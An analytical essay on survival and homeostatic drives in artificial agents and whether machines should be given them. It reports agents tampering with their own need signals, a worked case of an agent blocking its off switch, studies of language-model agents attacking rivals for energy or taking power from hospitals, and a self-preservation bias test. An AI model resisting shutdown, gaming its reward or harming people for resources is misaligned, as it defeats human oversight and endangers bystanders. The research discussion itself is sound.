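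Hundreds of generations of evolution didn't give these agents a dislike of pitfalls. A designer could have written one in a minute, though it might have kept the agents away from food near the pits. Kanagawa and Doya didn't test any programmed weights, so their results can't settle whether a programmed dislike would have helped. Their results show that evolution can produce quite different values in the same world, including some that a sensible designer would have rejected.

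### What programmed needs have achieved

Designers have had some success as well. Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, gave a robot several drives on a common scale and let their priorities change during its life. According to *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016), their system could balance different needs, such as protein, fat and water, by adjusting the reward to the agent's internal state. This is a sensible compromise, because the designer has to know that water matters but not exactly how much. Konidaris and Barto illustrated the system with one experiment and did not compare it with evolved drives. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, ran three sets of experiments to see how different kinds of pleasure affected the choices of a robot that had to survive with programmed homeostasis.

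*On Reward Function for Survival* is more critical of this tradition, noting that nearly all earlier studies of survival used hand-written rewards, which don't guarantee survival strategies. For example, a fixed reward for every meal would give the forager as much reason to eat at an energy of 150 as at 20, and no reason to get warm. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) cites an earlier study that found this kind of failure, in which a simple reward for capturing food did not lead to homeostatic behaviour.

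Drive-based rewards do better here because they take account of the body. The agents in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* have internal states that change even when they do nothing, and severe fatigue forces them to rest. They have to learn how their bodies respond to their actions, as well as where things are. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi have since used homeostatic rewards to produce integrated behaviour in robots. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues describes a different design, in which a separate learner handles each need and the learners compete to choose the next action.

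Experimenters often add death to these designs in a way that makes the results harder to interpret. *CTCS-HRRL* describes one experiment in which each run ended when the agent's internal state strayed from its set point. An agent that regulates itself well then gets more time to learn and collect rewards, so its good behaviour could result partly from the stopping rule as well as from the drive.

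The digit-reading network built by Man and colleagues is a more unusual test because its programmed need affects how fast it learns. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a paper about agents that help one another, calls a body vulnerable when a poor internal state makes that state harder to correct. The network fits this description because a bad learning rate can leave it less able to choose a better one.

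Man and colleagues compared the homeostatic network with two others, one with a constant learning rate and one whose rate drifted randomly. They ran each version 20 times on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. To simulate a changing environment, they swapped the labels of two categories, so that every picture of a 0, for example, counted as a 9. With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate, and the homeostatic network was only slightly behind it at up to about 10 swaps per pass through the training data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one for every 100 pictures, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the homeostatic network kept improving. When periods of low and high swap rates alternated, the homeostatic network had the best average accuracy, although it raised its learning rate during the periods of frequent swaps and was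 slow to lower it afterwards.

This is a real advantage in a changing world, but it may have little to do with having needs. In the experiment, which involved no evolution, all three networks began with a learning rate of 0.005, and the constant one had to keep it. Man and colleagues don't report how a constant network with a higher rate would have handled the storms, and they didn't compare their method with standard ones that adjust the learning process, such as Adam. A network that tried a higher and a lower rate at regular intervals, instead of depending on digits to change its rate, might have done just as well.

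### An agent that can reset its own needs

Such drives can also fail however well the designer chose them, for example if the forager could set its energy reading to 100 without eating. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents a similar action. The agents lived in a small simulated room where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. They had three programmed needs, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, all of which might help them reach the goal. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, and any fall in it earned a reward.

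All 20 agents with slowly growing needs learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 agents rewarded only for reaching the goal. Metoyer then added an action that set all three needs to zero. Across four training conditions, only 2 of 80 agents with this action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, where the agent had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, none of the 20 agents with the action succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

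Metoyer proves that the programmed reward gave these agents no reason to prefer easy satisfaction to work, though they appeared to. The drive starts at $3\times0.5^2=0.75$, so by the same algebra that Keramati and Gutkin used, no agent can earn more than 0.75 in total by relieving its needs. Reaching the goal quickly adds almost 1. The best route that solves the task earns at least 1.46 in every layout Metoyer checked, even with later rewards discounted. The trained agents earned about 0.7, so they did badly by their own programmed standard.

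The agents didn't even come to focus on resetting their needs. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and when the needs grew slowly they used the reset less often than they would have by chance. Metoyer's explanation is that an agent acting at random already resets its needs about once every seven steps, and so gets nearly all the available relief. The steady supply of small rewards may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal, though this is untested.

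Penalizing agents for using the reset solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, only 3 of 20 agents learned the task, but with a penalty of 0.1 all 20 did. This is encouraging for designers who can penalize tampering, but less so if a robot finds a way to tamper that its designer didn't anticipate and so didn't penalize.

Metoyer's results also suggest that programmed needs helped less than the agents' success without the reset implies. Agents whose needs grew back took a median of about 312,000 steps to first solve the task, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs never did, and which therefore got only one-off rewards for the key and the door. If hunger is useful because it keeps coming back, the recurring needs should have made learning faster. The designer seems to have helped by rewarding the right steps towards the goal, and the needs' return added no measurable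 benefit.

The study covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and no agent died when its needs went unmet. Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards. The statistics are more trustworthy than usual in this field, because Metoyer wrote down the predictions before each round and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed.

### When the designer picks the wrong number

The forager's set point for energy is 100, and a meal adds 40. If its temperature is right, a meal brings it closer to the set point only when its energy is below 80. This threshold leaves plenty of time to find food.

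Suppose the designer chooses a set point of 25 instead. Eating is then rewarded only when energy is below 5, and the walk to the meal uses 5 units, so by the time food is attractive, the forager can't reach it alive. With a set point of 10, eating is never rewarded. Even at zero energy, a meal would take the forager from 10 units below its set point to 30 above it, for a reward of −20. Both failures occur because the set point is too low for the size of the meals, not because of a fault in the drive formula or the learning.

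How much harm a set point that is too high does depends on the environment. With a set point of 1,000, the forager would eat every meal it found, which is harmless if food is plentiful and overeating has no ill effects. If predators waited near the food, the forager would keep going back and risking attack long after it had eaten enough.

Needs that grow too fast can also cause trouble. In Metoyer's key-and-door task with no reset, none of the 20 agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step got stuck in a pointless cycle. When the needs grew about five times faster, 18 of 20 kept picking things up over and over. This kept their need to grasp low but left their other needs unmet, and it earned them much less than solving the task would have. Every agent solved the ball task, even when the needs grew faster still, so testing fast-growing needs on that task alone would have missed the problem.

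Leaving out a variable can be as bad as choosing the wrong number, as with the rewards that did not include thirst. To avoid that mistake, a designer has to know that thirst interferes with eating.

### Evolved values go out of date as well

Selection avoids many such mistakes by eliminating the animals that have them, but only for the conditions in which those animals lived. Kanagawa and Doya mention Darwin's observation that Galápagos finches, which had evolved without predators, weren't afraid of humans. Fearlessness did their ancestors no harm and kept them from fleeing harmless things. It became dangerous only when people arrived. A designer who had heard that people were coming could have programmed a robot finch to fear them, but selection couldn't prepare the real finches before people arrived.

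Saccharin, addictive drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain resemble Metoyer's reset in that they can reward an animal without meeting any need. An evolved drive is a rule of thumb that was associated with survival and reproduction in the past. The box-opening reward that Singh and colleagues found is a small example. If an agent with this reward were moved to a world where the boxes are empty, it would still find half-open boxes slightly less unpleasant and would waste energy on them.

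Selection could correct such a mistake over generations, with many deaths along the way, but programmed agents like MAI need their designer to correct it. She can change the number in every agent at once if she notices and understands the problem. *Mimicking Evolution* points out that evolving rewards keep changing, so there is no clear final version to settle on.

Each of Kanagawa and Doya's runs took about 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor to produce a handful of numbers per species. Supporters of programming are right that setting these numbers by hand would be quicker, but they still have to show that the results would be as good.

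### What a fair comparison would look like

No published study seems to have compared hand-set and evolved survival drives on equal terms. Singh and colleagues come closest, but they compared two groups of rewards that were both found by search. Comparing results across separate studies doesn't help much, because an agent might survive because its simulated world is easier rather than because its drives are better.

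Kanagawa and Doya's simulation would suit the experiment well because prey there learn their behaviour from scratch, so a researcher could replace the four inherited weights and change nothing else. One group of newborn prey would receive weights from animals born late in an evolutionary run. Another would receive weights from designers who had read the rules of the world but never seen it running. The researcher should use many designers and many evolutionary runs, since a single brilliant guess or unlucky lineage could otherwise decide the result.

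Another group of designers should be free to test their weights, using no more simulated time than evolution had. This group should be separate because a designer who tries fifty settings and keeps the best is carrying out selection by hand. If the designers who tested did as well as evolution and the others did much worse, that would suggest the success came from trial and elimination, whether by evolution or by a designer. Some designers should also be able to use set points and a drive formula instead of the four weights, because otherwise the experiment would test Kanagawa and Doya's form of reward rather than homeostasis.

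Prey and predators in this world evolve together, so prey with evolved weights would have an unfair advantage against predators that had adapted to those prey's relatives. Using predators from unrelated runs would make the comparison fairer. The researcher would then switch evolution off to keep the weights fixed, measure how long the prey lived, and count their offspring.

The researcher should then change the world without warning, for example by making food scarce, giving predators larger mouths, or adding pitfalls. With the weights still fixed, this would show which drives cope better with conditions they were neither designed nor evolved to handle. Finally, the researcher could switch evolution back on for one set of prey, let the designers revise the weights of another, and see which set recovers first and how many animals die in the meantime.

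A clear win for the designers would still leave some doubt about more complicated agents. A person can consider four weights one at a time, and the rules of this world fit on a page. An animal inherits far more than four preferences and lives in a world whose rules nobody has written down. Even the thirsty agent, in a world of only 36 squares, needed a penalty that few people would have guessed.

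## Whether machines should be given survival drives

An agent that won such a comparison would be good at staying alive, and its designer would eventually want to switch it off. Whether the agent has any reason to prevent this depends on how she answered the objection that its death was fake.

A contented forager has no reason to resist being switched off, since by its programmed standard it loses nothing by being deleted. It would have a reason if the designer added a bonus for existing. With a bonus of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, its future would be worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$, so it would use 5 units of energy to block the off switch if it could. Other answers to the objection that survival drives are fake also make death a real loss, and the better they succeed, the more the agent loses by being switched off. Without backups, for example, deletion is permanent, and a leaky robot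 boat that loses power for an hour may sink.

### The case for machines that can die

People who want such agents anyway often have difficult settings in mind. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, mention eldercare, disaster response and space missions. They think a machine will cope better with surprises, and treat people better, if it can be harmed too. Damasio is a co-author, and the paper builds on his earlier proposal with Man for robots that can be damaged.

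In their framework, an agent has sensors, actuators that carry out its actions, and a policy, its rule for choosing what to do. A terminal state is one the agent can't leave, whatever it does. An agent is mortal if its world contains such states and nobody resets it from outside. It is vulnerable to the extent that changes in its sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely.

The forager would be mortal if its designer never restored it, but it isn't vulnerable, because it sees and walks as well with 1 unit of energy left as with 100. The designer could make it vulnerable by weakening its eyesight as its energy falls, which is one of the methods they suggest for simulations. Each missed meal would then make the next one harder to find. They accept this drawback because they think an agent can't get much better unless the world can also make it worse.

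An agent that has to last a long time in an unpredictable world can't prepare for each danger separately. Christov-Moore and colleagues conclude that it should keep its options open by maximising empowerment, a measure of its influence over the future that Guckelsberger and Salge also recommend. This is reasonable, since a dead agent has no empowerment, but it amounts to a drive to control whatever affects the agent's survival, including anyone who can switch it off.

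They then argue that an agent that seeks control has reason to care for other agents, because others can open up possibilities or close them off. Two robots may be able to lift a beam that neither could lift alone, so each has a reason to keep the other working. They also suggest that the boundary of such an agent's self can move. The agent may come to treat whatever coordinates reliably with it as an extension of itself, and so look after it.

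This argument seems to fit eldercare poorly. A man with advanced dementia is hard to predict and can't help a robot lift a beam. A robot that valued him for widening its options would have little reason to look after him, and it could make him far more predictable by locking his door. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that restricting others is often a bad long-term strategy, but this is less likely to be true between a capable machine and a frail patient than it may be between equals.

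They also expect mortal agents to be careful about irreversible actions. This caution would be valuable in a powerful machine, but it would also count against letting anyone permanently delete the machine, since that is irreversible too. They acknowledge that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. They give no evidence for either comparison.

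The paper reports no experiments of its own and draws some of its support from simulations of agents that try to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible. These agents go straight to food when their energy is low and roam otherwise, so they avoid dying without an explicit reward for surviving. One of them also gave up some of its own freedom so that a simulated pet could move more. But the researchers had included the pet's states in that agent's own representation, so the result is weak evidence that an agent would come to care about a pet without such design.

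### Feeding a hungry partner

The most direct evidence on care comes from *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024). Its first simulation imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can either eat or pass food to the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is High or Low, and at each step an unfed agent with High energy has a 0.1 probability of dropping to Low. If either agent stays Low for ten steps, the run ends for both.

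When the Possessor's drive depended only on its own energy, it rarely passed any food. Letting it see the Partner's energy made no real difference. It learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's drive to its own:

$$D=D_{\text{possessor}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

In this simulation, an agent's drive is about 3.00 when its energy is Low and 0.05 when it is High. Passing food to a hungry Partner therefore earns the Possessor half the difference, about 1.47. A Possessor with High energy that doesn't eat has a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry, an average loss of about 0.29. A Possessor that could also see the Partner's energy fed it more selectively, while one that couldn't see it passed food often in case the Partner was hungry.

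The first simulation is not a fair test of the idea that vulnerability leads to care, although its result seems to count against it. Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind agents that want to go on existing. The Partner's death ended the run for the Possessor too, so a Possessor that valued its own future would have had a reason to feed the Partner. The drive formula gave it no such reason, because the Possessor could keep its energy High until the run ended by eating at every step, and it received no penalty when the run ended.

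Yoshida and Man's third simulation comes closer. Two agents moved around a field, and at each step either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it, so each stood to gain from a partner that would rescue it. This shared vulnerability alone was not enough for the agents to learn to help in this experiment, though agents with longer training or better memories might have discovered that rescues are worth returning. When the agents also had the shared drive, one fetched food for its stranded partner and got it moving again.

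In the 2025 version, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the Possessor can no longer access the Partner's energy directly. It sees an "emotional expression" of five numbers, learns from its own case which expressions go with which energy levels, and uses this to estimate the Partner's energy. In a small corridor world, pairs lasted about 350 steps when the Possessor could read the Partner but didn't share its drive, compared with 333 steps for a Partner that started at its set point and never ate. When the Possessor shared the drive and had learned to read the Partner's expressions, pairs lasted between about 2,100 and 2,800 steps on average.

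The method works because both agents show hunger in the same way. A robot that learned how it looks when its own battery is low would learn nothing about a hungry person's face, so its designer would have to teach it to read people in some other way.

Yoshida and Man conclude that helping seems to require some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis. In their experiments, the designer supplied that motivation by adding a term to a formula. If she has to add concern for the partner separately, it isn't clear why she also needs the survival drive. She could leave out that drive, $D_{\text{possessor}}$, and motivate the agent only to relieve its partner's hunger.

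### Goals that an agent can finish

Set points may still be useful for safety, whatever they regulate. Roland Pihlakas, who works on AI safety, argues that goals with set points are safer than goals without limit. The forager makes this plausible because it stops collecting food once its energy reaches the set point. An agent that earned a point for every unit of energy it collected would never have enough, so it would always have a reason to take someone else's food and to avoid being switched off.

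However, a set point limits the value of a variable, not what an agent may do to keep it there. If the forager has to be sure of eating tomorrow, ten stored meals are safer than one, and ten meals behind a fence are safer still. People need a body temperature of about 37°C, and to maintain it they have cut down forests and dug coal mines. An agent with set points is probably fairly safe if it looks only a few steps ahead. If it plans for years and can never be certain of its supplies, it may have nearly as much reason to gather resources as an agent whose goal has no limit. Christov-Moore and colleagues want agents of this far-sighted kind.

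### Self-preservation without a survival drive

The obvious precaution is to leave survival drives out of machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) found it reassuring that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to protect itself. The argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom also made, is that an agent has to keep operating to achieve almost any goal (summarised in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). A robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels can't deliver them while it is switched off. The same goes for an agent whose only goal is to relieve its partner's hunger. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) gives the same explanation for recent reports of AI agents resisting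 deactivation. He attributes the behaviour to goals, combined with tools and an awareness of the situation, and not to a survival instinct.

Even if capable agents will protect themselves anyway, programming them to do so adds to the risk Omohundro described, because it removes the cases in which being switched off would serve an agent's own goal. The parcel robot, for example, has a reason to step aside for a faster robot, because more parcels will be delivered, but it would lose that reason if it treated its own survival as the final standard.

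*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias* turns this difference into a test for language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model has to recommend whether a new system should replace an old one, first in the role of the old system and then in the role of the new one, with the same performance figures. A model that based its recommendation only on performance would choose the same system both times. The test counts how often a model instead recommends keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second. This bias was strongest when the systems' performance differed by less than 2%, which left the most room to argue either way.

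It is still unclear how strongly AI models tend toward self-preservation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and rates their evidence as weak but positive. Both studies put models in artificial crises. In one, a harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so the model may have been solving a puzzle rather than protecting itself.

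### Language models that run out of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid, in a world based on the 1996 simulation Sugarscape. Agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 from each piece of food. Masumori and Ikegami didn't tell the agents to survive, but did tell them that an agent would die if its energy dropped below zero, and that agents could attack and kill one another for energy.

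In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half of theirs. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of its trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, even though they are larger than several of the other peaceful models.

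Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking altogether according to the paper's table, though the text gives the opposite result. Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a real survival instinct, since it faded when the danger was only a game. But one sentence probably wouldn't nearly remove a real instinct, and GPT-4o may instead have been continuing a story about starving agents the way such stories usually go.

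The samples are also small. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but its percentages and standard deviations fit six per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, by a standard exact test.

In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure from the north. When the path was safe, GPT-4o went every time. When the path crossed poison and the agents were warned that stepping on it would soon kill them, GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as survival taking priority over the task. But an agent whose only goal was the treasure might also refuse, because it couldn't fetch the treasure if it died on the way. Three of the largest models complied every time despite the poison, though they made only about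 half as much progress north as they did on the safe path.

Masumori and Ikegami think their results arose because human writing is full of reasoning about survival, which evolution helped to shape, and models absorb that reasoning in training. If so, an agent could acquire something like evolved drives without evolving or being programmed to have them. The experiment fits this explanation, but it can't show whether the agents have a drive or only imitate one well.

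Nobody seems to have repeated the study directly. The nearest independent work is *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), which made survival the agents' stated goal. Four copies of the same model had to last 13 turns, using 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid, which gave 10 units but took power from hospitals and homes. Across 11 models and 570 runs, some models almost never tapped the grid. Others tapped it up to 36 times in a run, even when they had started with enough power to survive, so the threat of death can't explain their behavior in those runs. Scarcity did worsen behavior in nearly half of the models, which gives some support to Masumori and Ikegami.

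The agents could also have given one another power, but almost none did. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was generous in the Sugarscape world, didn't share power either, although it left the grid alone. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Mohammadi and Yavari also programmed a different kind of drive, giving each agent a "guilt" variable that rose when it tapped the grid and a "satisfaction" variable that rose when it shared power or joined the others. When either variable passed a threshold, the program added a description of the feeling to the text the agent read next. Forbidden taps fell by up to 54%. Cooperation rose by more than 1,000%, but from a starting level near zero.

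### Maternal instincts and hardwired objectives

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants designers to give AI maternal instincts rather than the survival drive that evolution put first. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reports his speech at a Las Vegas conference that August. Like Omohundro, Hinton expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control. He doesn't think people can stay in charge of machines smarter than they are. He bases his proposal on the only case he knows of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother.

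LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own proposal. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity* describes LeCun's proposal as wiring AI systems so that they can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. These would include empathy, submission to humans, and many simple rules such as not running people over. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes him calling the guardrails "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans".

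Hinton and LeCun both want to copy evolution's method of building in a drive before the animal has learned any reason for it, but they would change what the drive is for. They agree less than LeCun's reply implies. LeCun wants machines that submit, and Hinton thinks submission won't last. Hinton's model is a mother, who responds to her baby's cries but also decides when it goes to bed. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". If that is why he prefers them, his proposal deliberately gives up the off switch and relies entirely on the designer having built the care in correctly.

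Evolution got the parenting drive only roughly right. LeCun points out that it also makes people protect helpless animals of other species, a welcome side effect. The same kind of drive makes a small bird feed the cuckoo chick in its nest. A machine's care would also depend on cues, in this case chosen by its designer, and they could lead it to protect the wrong thing.

Hinton has also said, in an interview quoted in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself." Yoshida and Man's Possessor falls short of this because it weights its own needs twice as heavily as its Partner's. Raising the Partner's weight from 0.5 to 2 would reverse that, but the agent would still let the Partner go 10 units short to relieve more than 20 units of its own need. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* therefore aims for a boundary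 instead of a weight. Once the network has learned to care, no amount of reward should make crossing the boundary worthwhile. This would stop the agent from trading its care for reward, but it would also make a mistake in what the agent learned harder to correct.

### Could anyone wrong such an agent?

The dangers discussed so far are to people, but if a designer really gives an agent something to lose, she may also have moral obligations to the agent.

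Parents can't excuse neglecting a child by pointing out that they created it. If low energy is bad for an agent itself, a designer who gave it its needs on purpose can't excuse starving it that way either. Van Hateren thought it would presumably be unethical to control the breeding of the self-copying agents he warned against. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic, and that we should take seriously the possibility that they matter morally. An agent that learns, plans and works to keep itself going would be a natural candidate for moral concern because of its agency, even if nobody could tell whether it felt anything.

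Having something at stake doesn't seem to be enough for a machine to be wronged. By the enactive standard, a bacterium has more at stake than any robot so far, yet few people think it wrong to kill bacteria. Starving a mouse is wrong largely because hunger hurts the mouse. Seth doubts that a conventional computer could feel anything, and Man and Damasio allow that their machines might only act as if they had feelings. If so, adding a death condition makes these machines easier to break but doesn't make it wrong to let them break.

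The second side seems stronger for every agent described so far, because none of them gives much reason to think it suffers. More capable agents will be harder to judge. People usually recognise suffering in animals by how the animals avoid harm and struggle to stay alive, but a programmed survival drive produces this behaviour whether or not the agent feels anything. One agent in the Sugarscape world apologised to its victim before attacking, explaining that it needed energy to survive. Some players mourned their norns on weaker evidence of feeling. Giving machines survival drives would therefore make people more likely to believe that machines suffer, and make the machines' behaviour a less reliable guide to whether they do.

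A designer who is unsure can make switching off an agent less serious by saving its complete state when she stops it, so that she can restart it later with everything it had learned. The agent would then have less reason to resist, and she would be less to blame if switching it off turned out to matter. But this kind of backup made the forager's death look fake, and an agent she can always restart is not mortal in the sense that Christov-Moore and colleagues want.
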